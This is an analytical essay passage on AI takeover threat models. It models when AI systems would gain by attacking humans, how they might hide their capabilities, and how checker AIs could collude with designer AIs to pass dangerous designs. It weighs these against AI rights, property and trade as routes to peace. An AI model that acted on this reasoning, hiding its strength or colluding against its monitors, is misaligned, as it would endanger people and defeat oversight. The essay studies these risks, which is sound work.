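The law transfers 1,500 from humans to the AI when they exploit it and it doesn't fight back. An exploited AI now gets 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by attacking, so it does better to obey. Humans still prefer exploiting an obedient AI, which brings them 3,500, to ignoring it, which brings them 3,000. The outcome is peaceful, but oddly, if people became kinder and left the AI alone, it would do best by attacking them, gaining 5,000 instead of 3,000.

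The arrangement is also fragile. Let *G* be what humans would get by attacking an AI that did not fight back, and let *s* be the amount the law transfers to the AI. An exploited AI obeys only if *s* is more than 1,000, and humans prefer exploiting it to ignoring it only if *G* − *s* is more than 3,000, so both conditions can hold only if *G* is more than 4,000. If *G* is 5,000, any transfer between 1,000 and 2,000 works. Salib and Goldstein show that if *G* is 3,999, no transfer works, even though the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Lawmakers could not measure *G* accurately enough to know which case they were in.

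This assumes that whatever the AI gains from its rights, humans lose. That is probably too pessimistic for some rights. Storing an inactive system's data might cost a company very little, while the prospect of running again could matter a great deal to the system. If humans lost only half a unit for each unit the AI gained, a transfer could work whenever *G* was above 3,500, including in the case with 3,999.

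Making the promise believable is harder. The more valuable an AI system's labour becomes, the more humans give up by respecting its rights, and the more tempted they will be to repeal them. An AI that expects a repeal has a reason to attack first, and humans who realise this have a reason to attack before it does. This would get worse as the AI became more capable, because a side that is stronger now but expects to be weaker later may prefer to fight while it can still win. Political scientists call this the Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens' growing power.

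### Many small contracts

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems private law rights, meaning the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. Companies already have these rights, although they aren't human and pursue their own goals. These rights would not let humans and AI make an enforceable peace treaty, because if one side destroyed the other, there might be no court left to hear the case and nobody left to bring it.

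Humans and AI systems could still make ordinary bargains. An AI system needs computing power to pursue almost any goal, and at present humans own all the computers. Someone with computers to spare could let the system use them for its own purposes in exchange for the design of a new vaccine. But under present law, the human could accept the design and then refuse to provide the computing power. The company that owned the system could also confiscate whatever the system received, or forbid the deal.

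Without a court, a buyer and a seller face the same payoffs as Bill and Rose with their caps. A court removes the reward for cheating by making the cheat pay compensation. In Salib and Goldstein's example, if one party performs and the other does not, both end up with 2 after damages and litigation costs. Each party is then better off performing, because it gets 3 instead of 2 if the other performs and 2 instead of 1 if the other doesn't.

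Contracts would do little for an AI system without the other two rights. If anyone could take its earnings, it would gain nothing by working for them, and if people could damage it without penalty, their offers would amount to threats. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized all the property of its victims, many of them merchants of Jewish descent. They quote the historian Pieter Emmer, who says foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants because they could not recover loans from anyone the Inquisition had imprisoned.

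A single trade is still worth only 3, while a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000. But trading partners can trade again, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking. The choice then looks like this:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0, 5,000 | over 5,000 each |

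The right to make contracts has an advantage over a bare right to stay switched on because both parties gain from every exchange. Humans would then have a selfish reason to respect AI rights, which would make it easier for an AI system to trust them to do so. AI systems that owned property would also have something to lose, which Salib and Goldstein would use to punish them for violence, fraud and building up their own power.

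### How secure the contractual peace would be

The figure of 1,667 trades gives equal weight to trades now and trades in the distant future. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this in a footnote, where they suggest that impatience would generally just increase the number of trades needed. That is true only if each trade counts for more than 0.9994 as much as the one before. At 0.999, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000, which is short of the 5,000 required.

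This is less demanding than it sounds, because trades can be frequent. If a party values next year's gains at 95 per cent of this year's, about 86 such trades a year would be enough, worth a total of 258 a year, or about 5 per cent of the prize for attacking. An economy with billions of contracts between humans and AI could easily exceed that, as long as the prize stayed fixed.

Mutual fear is a more serious problem. The last table still has an equilibrium in which both sides attack, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Contract rights would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which peace is the best outcome but each side has to trust the other to choose it. Suppose that peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to an AI system and that it must decide once and for all whether to attack. It will choose trade only if it thinks the chance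 of a human attack is below one half. That limit rises to five in six if trade is worth 10,000, and falls to about one in a thousand if trade is worth 5,001. The gains from trade therefore have to be much larger than the gains from attack for peace to last when the two sides suspect each other.

Law might reduce that suspicion. Salib and Goldstein argue that it would matter even if it could not force either side to obey, because it would give everyone a Schelling point, an outcome that people settle on because each expects the others to do so. If police officers, judges and soldiers all expect one another to uphold AI contracts, an attack on AI systems becomes harder to organise. Wars often begin because the two sides disagree about who would win, so knowing more about the other side's strength would also help. For this reason, Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a general right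 to privacy.

The model also treats all humans as one player and all AI systems as another. Salib and Goldstein defend this for the first general AI, since millions of copies with identical goals might act as one. Human interests are much more divided. A company that could seize an AI system's computers would keep the profit, while everyone would suffer if the peace collapsed. To prevent such seizures, human courts would have to rule repeatedly for AI systems against people, even when the public sympathised with the people. A few well-publicised failures could convince AI systems that their rights were worthless.

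### Limits of power and timing

Salib and Goldstein say that private law rights are no panacea. One condition for peace is that people continue to have something worth buying. Trade in land, metals and other resources can bring gains only until those who value the resources most have bought them. After that, peace depends on AI systems wanting human labour. Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage could lead AI systems to want it even after they become better than people at every task, but does not guarantee it.

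Another condition is that AI systems are neither too weak nor too powerful. Humans have little to fear from a low-power system because they can switch it off, while a high-power system could reliably defeat humanity and might need nothing from it. Rights can change the outcome only between these extremes, although Salib and Goldstein expect that range to be wide. Lawmakers who granted rights too early would give up control over systems that people could still safely switch off, but if they waited too long, the systems could take what they wanted without a contract. The right moment would be hard to judge because it depends on the systems' abilities, which a system planning an attack would have reason to hide.

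They would also withhold two rights that might let AI systems upset the balance of power. A right to self-improvement could let a system become much stronger quickly, and humans who expected this might no longer think its other rights worth honouring. A right to reproduce could be equally destabilising, because software is so easy to copy that AI systems might soon outnumber people many times over. If the copies worked together, private law rights might no longer give them a reason to keep the peace.

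These restrictions would be hard to maintain alongside the rights that Salib and Goldstein favour. An AI system that can make contracts and own property can buy the computing power it needs to run more copies of itself. Salib and Goldstein consider the objection that AI systems would use their rights to gather strength, and reply that wherever the rights made any difference, the expected effect would be good. But a system that could not win a war today might earn enough through trade to win one later, and in that case the rights would have done harm. Penalties for building up power might prevent this, but only while the courts could still enforce them.

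### What the winner could do alone

The model leaves out what happens after a victory. Trade adds value in every round, while the winner of a war collects 5,000 once and the game ends. A real winner would go on producing with the resources it had captured. AI systems that had defeated humanity, for example, could run factories and power stations for as long as they could maintain them.

A simple calculation, which does not come from Salib and Goldstein, illustrates how much difference this makes. Suppose peace is worth *t* to an AI system in each period, and life after victory is worth *a* per period. The system wins a war with probability *p*, war causes a one-off loss of *c*, and defeat is worth nothing. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, *w* is the weight on the next period.

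Permanent peace is worth *t* / (1 − *w*). Going to war now is worth *p* × *a* / (1 − *w*) − *c*. Multiplying both by (1 − *w*) shows that the AI prefers peace, or is at least indifferent, when

*t* ≥ *p* × *a* − (1 − *w*) × *c*.

Suppose that *t* is 10, *p* is 0.9, *c* is 20 and *w* is 0.95. If the AI could get 8 per period alone (*a* = 8), the right-hand side is 6.2, which is less than 10, so peace holds. If *a* is 15, the right-hand side is 12.5 and the AI prefers war. Over the whole future, peace is worth 200 to the AI in both cases, while war is worth 124 in the first and 250 in the second. The AI prefers war once *a* rises above about 12.2.

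The calculation also separates peace through need from peace through fear. If *a* is no greater than *t*, the AI has no reason to attack, even if victory is certain and war has no cost, because it would be no better off without people. If *a* is greater than *t*, peace depends on the risks and costs of war. With *a* at 15, the AI would keep the peace if its chance of victory fell to 0.73 or the cost of war rose to 70. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand" system, which would make victory less attractive by destroying resources the AI values if the AI took over. That might deter an attack, but it would not make the AI need people more, and an accident could set the system off.

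A more patient AI system again has more reason to attack if it would do better alone. With *a* still at 15, a system that gave the next period a weight of 0.95 would attack, while one that gave it a weight of 0.8 would keep the peace because the immediate losses from war would matter more to it.

An AI system could also trade for now and attack later. Suppose that *t* stays at 10 while *a* starts at 8 and grows by 5 per cent a period. If victory fixed the winner's income at the level *a* had reached by then, war would become the better choice after nine periods. If *t* grew at the same rate as *a*, peace would hold. Trade could change both *t* and *a*. If an AI system hired people to build robots, their work would make peace more valuable to it until the robots were finished. The robots would then make it easier for the system to manage without people.

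Humans have their own version of the inequality, and they would not necessarily have to give up AI if they won. Salib and Goldstein say that a company switches off a misaligned system because it hopes to replace it with a better one. For humans, *a* is therefore the value of life with that replacement, discounted for the chance that it is misaligned too. Their chance of victory would be highest early on, before the present system became stronger, and the system would know this. The ability to train a replacement would be humans' best outside option, but keeping it would give their current AI partner a lasting reason to fear them.

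## The case that AI systems would cooperate with each other and leave humans out

AI systems that could neither overpower nor ignore each other would have good reasons to agree on rules and keep them. Sceptics accept this but doubt that the rules would cover people. Systems that kept rules because they were evenly matched would not have that reason to keep them toward someone much weaker. David Hume gave the classic version of this worry long before AI existed.

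### Justice among equals

In section III of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume argues that justice, by which he mainly means respect for property, exists because it is useful. If everything were so plentiful that nobody needed to own anything, or so scarce that respecting property meant starving, justice would have no use. He then imagines a species living among us that is rational but so weak in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment. Hume thinks we would owe such creatures gentle treatment but not justice. They could own nothing against our will, because "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions".

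The creatures would be intelligent enough to understand a promise and know that we had broken it, but they could do nothing about it, so we would gain nothing by keeping it. Their only protection would be our kindness. Hume thought kindness was part of human nature, but an AI system might have none.

Hume thought this was plainly our position toward animals. He wrote that their superiority over American Indians had tempted Europeans to imagine themselves in the same position and to abandon all restraints of justice and even of humanity. In many countries, he added, men had reduced women to something like slavery. Men acting together were strong enough to keep this up, but Hume observed that women could commonly break up the alliance by influencing the men around them. A weaker group may therefore win protection without matching the stronger group's strength, if enough members of the stronger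 group are attached to members of the weaker one.

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) reaches a similar result from rational choice theory. Gauthier starts with agents who care only about their own goals and asks what limits on their conduct they would have reason to accept. He concludes that they should become constrained maximisers, who cooperate only with others of the same disposition. This benefits them because agents can partly tell what others are disposed to do, and so can exclude those who would cheat.

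The prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier allow a rough estimate of how well agents must tell honest partners from cheats. Suppose that half the population are constrained maximisers and the rest cheat whenever they can. Two constrained maximisers who recognise each other get 3 each, a cheat who deceives one gets 5 while the victim gets 0, and in every other pairing both get 1. Constrained maximisers then do better than cheats only if they recognise each other more than 2.5 times as often as cheats deceive them, which is impossible if cheats succeed more than 40 per cent of the time. AI systems that could inspect each other might easily meet this condition among themselves. They would have much less reason to be honest with people who couldn't tell honest systems from dishonest ones.

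Humans' weakness would be a separate reason for AI systems to leave them out. Gauthier thinks that beings can expect to benefit each other by cooperating only if their abilities are roughly equal or complementary. "Among unequals, one party may benefit most by coercing the other", he writes, and on his theory that party would have no reason to refrain. He accepts that this morality excludes animals and people with severe congenital disabilities.

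Gauthier does forbid agents to better themselves by making others worse off than they would have been in the agents' absence, which would rule out robbing people. But he defends this limit on the grounds that rational agents need it to keep their bargains with each other willingly, and an AI system that did not need people's compliance would not need the limit.

People have a better chance of being included if their abilities complement those of AI systems. In *Trading with Bandits* (2007), the economist Peter Leeson describes producers in precolonial west-central Africa who faced travelling middlemen strong enough to rob them. The producers took payment in advance for goods they would deliver later, so a middleman who had already paid wanted them alive and able to work. This gave the producers some safety even though they were weaker and had no court to protect them, but it would have failed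 if the middlemen had been able to make the goods themselves.

### Bargains that people cannot join

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. He also thinks that if twenty superintelligences with different goals shared a world with humanity, the natural outcome would be for them to cooperate with each other and not with humans. They could reach agreement by reasoning about each other's code, but people could not do this well enough to take part.

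If he is right, plans to have AI systems watch each other could fail. In one of his examples, people ask a system with the secret goal of making paperclips to check designs produced by another whose secret goal is making staples. Neither values the other's goal, but the designer can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its design through. A checker that can verify this commitment may end up with more paperclips by approving the design than by reporting the danger.

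AI systems might also side with each other without any such proofs. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* compares the situation to police separately questioning three suspects who haven't had a chance to agree on a story. Two of them know each other, so each can guess what alibi the other will invent. Their stories match, which makes the third suspect's look like a lie, even though neither of them wished him harm. AI systems might ally for the same reason if they find it easier to predict each other than to predict people.

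In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi doubts that AI systems would coordinate so smoothly. Even fully rational parties can fail to agree because they can't reveal their strength without giving away an advantage, or can't commit to keeping a promise. Sharing source code wouldn't help much, because neural networks are so opaque. AI systems might jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce an agreement, but one party could hide a back door in it. These are good reasons to doubt that many AI systems would act as one. But even without perfect trust, AI systems could leave humans out if they trusted each other more than they trusted us and were strong enough together.

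Groups of insiders don't always turn on everyone else. Prosecutors and defence lawyers, for example, share a jargon and meet each other far more often than they meet any one defendant, yet they don't usually conspire against the public. Yudkowsky replies that even all lawyers together could not easily exterminate everyone who isn't a lawyer.

One critic of the Foresight Institute's hope for voluntary cooperation compares our prospects with those of orangutans. Voluntary exchange has made humans rich but has done nothing for orangutans, which take no part in it. Orangutans are specialised for things that humans do badly, but this has not given them a place in the economy. People buy and sell the forests where orangutans live, and respect each other's property rights while cutting down the trees.

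Assadi answers such comparisons by citing the AI researcher Katja Grace, who argues that humans don't trade with ants mainly because the two can't communicate. Ants could do useful work such as cleaning pipes if we could ask them. AI systems can talk to people, so people could at least offer them a trade, but this is worth doing only if the AI systems want what people offer. The critic who wrote about orangutans adds that because people make systematic mistakes, far cleverer partners could offer them deals they would freely accept but that would leave them worse off.

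### What selection would favour

AI systems might come to exclude people without deciding to. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection requires only that AI systems differ, that later systems resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. Developers already meet these conditions when they copy and adapt the models that succeed. Selection would then favour traits that help a system spread, even bad traits. For example, a system that a business relies on is harder to switch off.

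Hendrycks considers biologists' main explanations of cooperation and asks whom each would benefit. Reciprocity works only while both sides have something to give. Humans rarely cooperate with ravens, and he expects people to have as little to offer far more capable AI systems. Kin selection favours helping a relative when the relative's gain, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss. AI systems could have much in common with each other and almost nothing with us. Hendrycks remarks that we are more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and that we would not like AI systems to treat us as we treat cows. Group selection rewards groups whose members help each other, but chimpanzees that are generous within their own troop attack other troops without mercy. Hall expected selection to give AI systems a conscience, but on Hendrycks's account selection could make them considerate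 only toward each other.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) identifies a problem that arises even while AI systems still depend on people. In its model, lineages compete with each other, where a lineage is a family of AI systems that share things like weights and infrastructure. A lineage that helps people uses only its own resources to do so, but if people flourish as a result and can support more AI, its competitors benefit too.

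AI systems that help people could lose ground to those that don't, even when the help benefits both. In an invented example, two AI lineages of equal size each double every generation. One then starts using a tenth of its resources to help people, who in return increase the growth factor of both lineages by 15 per cent. The helpful lineage now multiplies by 2.07 every generation and its rival by 2.3. Both grow faster than before, but after ten generations the helpful lineage's share has fallen from half to about 26 per cent.

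People can change this by rewarding the lineage that helps them. In Lo and Zhao's model, all the systems in a lineage may fail at once, and people may prefer to restore lineages that have helped them. Suppose each lineage in the example suffers one such failure during the ten generations, and people restore the helpful one to half its former size while the other recovers only a tenth. The helpful lineage then ends with about 64 per cent of the total. It loses this advantage if people can't tell which lineage helped them, or if its rival learns to restore itself equally well. People may also stop checking which lineage helped them, since checking takes effort and they share the benefit even if someone else does it. These results count against the idea that AI systems will look after people merely because all the systems depend on them, though they come from a model, and real developers can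 plan ahead in ways that natural selection cannot.

Selection among AI systems may do less to eliminate concern for people than Hendrycks fears. He thinks that systems valuing anything besides their own spread would lose to those that didn't. One alignment researcher argues that competition favours only agents that are patient and want resources, so a system that cared about the distant future of humanity could compete as hard as any other now and use its gains for that purpose later. This argument works for goals that can wait, but less well for keeping people alive, because they need food, energy and land while the competition is still going on.

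The same researcher expects many superintelligent systems, and does not think this makes alignment research less important. Whoever builds a system needs it to do what they want, whether or not it has rivals. Rivals may even make alignment harder, because an aligned system would have to be almost as competitive as the misaligned ones. The opposing view is that, if no system could quickly gain a decisive advantage, people could build many of them and remove the bad ones. This would help only as long as the AI systems could not join forces to prevent it.

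### Property and the fear of being next

Assadi thinks the rules that protect the weak also protect the strong from each other, whereas Hume assumed that the strong had no use for such rules. Property is secure when everyone expects everyone else to respect it. If AI systems robbed humans, none could count on keeping its own property. Even one that did keep it would find less to buy, because others would stop working and investing. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's contractual peace, Assadi's argument doesn't depend on AI systems' demand for human labour, and he thinks it would protect even people who did no work and lived on what they owned.

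Assadi asks why the rest of the United States doesn't rob Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other forty-nine states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. He thinks they refrain partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because nobody would trust that their own property was safe afterwards. He also describes Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and abolished private trade. The economy collapsed, and Lenin gave up the policy within a few years.

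How much protection this fear would give can be put as an inequality, though not one that Assadi uses. Let *h* be the share of the world's wealth that humans own, and suppose that AI systems would divide it in proportion to what each already has. Let *q* be the extra risk that an AI system later loses everything because property has become less secure. Robbing humans multiplies its holdings by 1 / (1 − *h*), but it keeps them only with probability 1 − *q*. It gains on average if

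(1 − *q*) / (1 − *h*) > 1,

which is the same as *q* < *h*. If humans own half of everything, even an extra risk of 40 per cent will not deter the AI systems. If humans own 1 per cent, an extra risk of 2 per cent will. The fear of being next therefore protects people better when they own little. Economic damage helps too. If humans own 20 per cent and the robbery destroys a tenth of all wealth, an extra risk of about 11 per cent is enough to make it a mistake.

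All this assumes that robbing humans would raise *q*, and Assadi's examples don't show that it would. The Bolsheviks threatened everyone's property, so nobody could feel safe. Alaskans differ from other Americans mainly in where they live, and a government that robbed them could just as easily rob Oregonians. AI systems might be able to distinguish more clearly between humans and themselves.

### Drawing a line around humans

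Current law allows humans, but not AI systems, to own property. This doesn't make homeowners feel less secure, because they don't expect a court to classify them as AI systems. If AI systems excluded humans in a similar way, they might feel equally sure that nobody would mistake them for humans.

Property rules have often excluded some people without making everyone else's property less secure. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the US Supreme Court upheld a federal land grant over an earlier purchase from Indian tribes, ruling that tribes had a right to occupy their land but could not sell it to private buyers. This made settlers' titles safer, because rivals could no longer challenge them with an older purchase from a tribe. English common law gave a husband his wife's money and goods when they married, and much of this remained in force until Parliament passed the Married Women's Property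 Acts of 1870 and 1882. Britain industrialised in the meantime, and male investors had no reason to fear the rule because it took property only from wives.

The removal of the Cherokees, which Assadi discusses, is a difficult case for his view. The Cherokees had treaties with the United States and had adopted the farming methods that Thomas Jefferson's policy encouraged, but Andrew Jackson's administration took their land and sent them to what is now Oklahoma. Assadi argues that this hurt Americans, because other tribes found it harder to take American offers seriously and the Indian Wars grew worse. But the people who lost trust were mostly already outside the group whose rights were protected. White farmers did not conclude that their own land was at risk, and Georgia gave Cherokee land to its white citizens by lottery.

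He considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything was clearly in the takers' interest. He says British colonists could not negotiate with the Tasmanians because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. In *Fate of a Free People* (1995), the historian Henry Reynolds writes instead that Tasmanians laid down their arms in return for promises from the colonial government's envoy, George Augustus Robinson. If Reynolds is right, being able to negotiate did not save the Tasmanians, because nobody could make the government keep its word.

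Excluding a group does more harm to insiders when they have financial claims on its members, as foreign lenders had on the Portuguese Inquisition's victims. AI systems that had lent money to people, or owned companies jointly with them, would have a similar reason to object to excluding humans. This makes humans harder to exclude in practice, though AI systems determined to rob people could agree to honour each other's claims first.

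Assadi accepts that a powerful and sharply separate society of AI systems would be more likely to rob humans if it met them suddenly. He expects many kinds of AI system to join mixed organisations with people gradually instead. He points out that Amazon is far more sophisticated than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet leaves him alone. However, both are subject to a government stronger than either of them, and humans and AI systems might not be. Assadi also thinks that most natural ways of dividing the world into groups never lead to war, and that alliances could easily include both humans and AI. Denying AI systems rights would make the division between them and humans more obvious. Slavery created such a division, and slaves who rebelled sometimes massacred free people indiscriminately.

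Mixed alliances of humans and AI systems are the strongest part of this reply, and they work much like the attachments that Hume thought protected women. An AI system that would lose its human partners has a reason to oppose other AI systems that want to exclude humans. But the case of the Cherokees shows that taking part in an economy does not protect a group if the law still treats it as a separate people.

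### AI systems that may be overtaken

An AI system also has a reason to support a rule that the strong spare the weak if stronger future systems are likely to overtake it. Assadi suggests something close to this by adapting the famous lines of Martin Niemöller, a Lutheran pastor who at first supported Hitler. Niemöller had assumed that the persecution would stay within certain bounds, and he turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation.

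An AI system might give up little by supporting such a rule. Suppose it would give up 1 per cent of what it has by sparing people, and it sees an even chance of being overtaken by another system able to take the rest. Sparing people is then worthwhile if it makes the other system about 2 percentage points more likely to spare it in turn.

But the later system would need its own reason to follow the precedent, and it would have one if it expected to be overtaken in turn. A system that knew it would always be the strongest would have no such reason. The system before it, expecting this, could then lose its own reason to follow the rule, and so on back to the first, as can happen to cooperation in a repeated game with a known last round. The rule is more likely to hold if no system can be sure that it is the last.

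A later system might also read the precedent narrowly. Older AI systems could propose that the strong spare only weaker AI systems, which would protect them but not people. This rule would suit them better than one based on ability, which a cleverer system could use to exclude them. But a successor might still treat old neural networks as a different kind of thing from itself, just as its predecessors had treated people, so a broader rule would be safer for the older systems. The precedent argument is therefore strong against a rule that only the cleverest count, but weaker against a rule that only machines do.

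### Whether strength decides who counts

Many philosophers deny that justice depends on what the strong have to gain. In *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990), Allen Buchanan distinguishes theories that give rights only to those who can contribute to cooperation from theories that base rights on features of the individual. Martha Nussbaum's *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) criticises social contract theories for imagining parties of roughly equal power who come together for mutual advantage. This excludes animals and people with severe disabilities from choosing the principles. On views like these, an infant has a claim to justice even though it can't threaten anyone, and Hume's creatures would have one too.

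This is a strong objection to Hume and Gauthier as accounts of what justice requires. But the sceptics are predicting how AI systems would behave, and a moral truth would affect that behaviour only if AI systems discovered it and acted on it. Hendrycks says that anyone relying on this must believe three things: that reasoning can discover which moral claims are true, that the true ones would be good for humans if AI systems applied them, and that AI systems would act on them even when other considerations conflicted with them.

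Even the second of these is doubtful. An AI system that tried to maximise the pleasure of all sentient beings might decide that humans use too much space and energy, and replace them with digital minds. One that followed Kant, and never treated a rational being merely as a means, would not kill us or lie to us but might do little for our welfare. John Rawls asked people to choose the rules of a society without knowing their place in it. Hendrycks notes that people doing this rarely consider that they might be a cow, and AI systems might overlook us in the same way.

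An impartial morality would at least make it harder to justify excluding humans. A rule that protects every being that can reason also protects humans, so AI systems could exclude them only by adding a further condition, such as a minimum level of intelligence. The systems would then have to accept that more intelligent beings could exclude them in the same way, or admit that they had chosen the condition to suit themselves. That would trouble an AI system only if it cared about being impartial, and a system could learn to argue about ethics without caring about that.

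Even a little concern for humans might be enough for a superintelligence to keep them alive, because doing so would take very few of its resources. Yudkowsky agrees that it would take few. He has said that a system that placed any noticeable value on human happiness could copy everyone's minds as it killed their bodies, then run the copies on a computer the size of a basketball. But he objects that nobody knows how to build a system that would care even that much.

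## Whether AI systems would be many, different and evenly matched

A community of AI systems could restrain its members only if there were many of them, their interests differed, and none could overpower the rest. The first condition looks the easiest to meet. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) pointed out that even if the first general AI systems were expensive to develop, copying them would be cheap, so they could spread quickly. Some developers also publish their models' weights, so anyone can download these "open-weight" models and run as many copies as their computers can handle.

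Counting copies of an AI system can mislead, because a million copies that one company can retrain overnight are closer to one member of the community than to a million. The number that matters is how many systems could resist the wishes of the others, which depends on who owns the computers and who controls the training.

### Why a balance might not last

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asks whether the leading AI project would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough of a lead in technology and other resources to take over the world. His answer depends mainly on how quickly AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this took days or weeks, two independent projects would probably not be going through it at the same time, but if it took decades, several probably would.

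To illustrate the cases in between, he imagines a project that takes nine months to get from human-level AI to a system that does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach superintelligence. A rival six months behind would reach the point of self-improvement in month 15, three months after the leader became superintelligent.

A leader might not use such an advantage. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945 and did not conquer the world. Bostrom thinks human leaders hold back partly because they are content with less than everything, unsure of winning, or afraid that their own side will turn on them. An AI system might have none of these restraints.

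A world that began with many powerful AI systems might not keep them, and Bostrom describes three ways this could happen, none of them certain. A later breakthrough could give one system the advantage that none gained from the first. Copies that share a goal could work together without the suspicion that limits the size of human organisations, so one group of copies might outgrow its rivals. The powers might also merge by treaty, particularly if AI made compliance easier to check.

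### Leads and lags between today's models

No AI model has held a long lead in recent years. The research institute Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, its Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year, according to figures from Epoch researcher Jaeho Lee reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the leading model has changed 17 times, and the median model has led for about seven weeks. These figures track models rather than companies, so the count can rise when a company replaces its own leading model, even if no rival has caught up.

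The gaps are wider outside the leading American companies. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight model was about four months behind the best closed one. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up once an older closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model had to have the higher estimated score, the lag would be six months.

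Epoch warns that the real gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies do not always release their best systems. Even so, these lags are much shorter than the four years between the first American and Soviet atomic bombs. They suggest that, for now, developers can soon match each other's advances.

This is good evidence that no developer has kept an important method to itself for long, but weaker evidence that AI systems would be evenly matched in a conflict. The index measures what a model can do on tests, not how many copies of it are running. Two systems with the same score would be badly mismatched if one had ten times as many computers as the other.

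### What happens if AI research speeds itself up

A four-month lead matters more when AI progress is fast. In Bostrom's example, a rival four months behind would reach the point of self-improvement a month after the leader had become superintelligent. A rival seven weeks behind would reach it more than a month before the leader became superintelligent, so the two might reach superintelligence close enough together to restrain each other.

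A simple calculation shows how the same lag can become a much larger advantage. Suppose that a system's strength doubles every *d* months and that a rival follows exactly the same path *L* months later. The leader is then always 2^(*L*/*d*) times as strong as the rival. With a lag of four months, the results are these:

| Time for strength to double | Leader's strength relative to the rival |
|---|---|
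| 12 months | 1.26 times |
| 4 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 16 times |
| Half a month | 256 times |

The rival never falls further behind in time, but in the last case the leader is stronger than a hundred such rivals combined. Goertzel and Pitt conceded that their community could not withstand this kind of sudden rise. The calculation assumes that strength has a single measure and that the rival cannot shorten its lag by copying the leader's methods, hiring its staff or stealing its weights.

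Sotala and Yampolskiy describe three ways in which general AI systems might suddenly become more numerous or more intelligent, each with a different effect on a balance between rivals. The first is a discovery that lets a system run on much less hardware. If it needed a tenth as much, its owner could run ten times as many copies on the same computers, but rivals could do the same once they learned the method. The second is for AI systems to design faster hardware, which would probably leave rivals more time to respond because the chips have to be manufactured. The third is for AI systems to improve their own software. This is the greatest threat to a balance because each improvement could speed up the next without any wait for manufacturing.

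Developers already use AI systems to write code and run experiments, but scores on Epoch's index up to April 2026 do not clearly show that this is greatly speeding up progress. If it were, the top scores might be climbing faster and the followers falling further behind. GPT-4 scored about 126 and held the lead until early 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April 2026. The top score therefore rose by roughly 16 points a year and then by roughly 13, with a margin of error of several points on each score. The lag of open models grew only slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026.

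These figures are only indirect evidence, because they measure finished models and not the research behind them. AI could be doing a growing share of the research while the remaining problems get harder, leaving the overall pace about the same. A speed-up would also appear first in unreleased models, which Epoch cannot score. The short lags of 2026 therefore show a rough balance among released models, but they don't show that it would last if AI systems did most of the research.

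### How alike the models are

A community of thousands of agents may run on only a few models. Even agents built on different models may think alike, since developers train the models on much of the same text with similar methods.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked more than 70 models the same 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. They used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

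Those numbers are less dramatic than they sound, because any two sensible answers to the same question will share a topic and some vocabulary, while answers to *different* questions have a similarity of only about 0.11. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction.

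The models clearly give some answers more often than others. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, about 80 per cent of the answers included a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how varied human answers would be. Asking the models for something original also made their answers more varied by most measures, though it did not clearly increase the number of distinct ideas.

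Models can favor the same metaphors without having the same interests. Two copies of one model, working for rival companies, could answer every question about ethics identically and still compete for the same contract, though the conflicting interests would be the companies'. Evidence about how models answer questions therefore does not settle whether they would develop interests of their own.

### Whether copies take on different roles

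Copies of one model begin with the same tendencies, but an agent's conduct also depends on its instructions and what it remembers. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (2024), ten agents shared a small language model, Llama 2, and started with no personality or memories. As they moved around a grid and sent messages to their neighbours, their measured personalities diverged.

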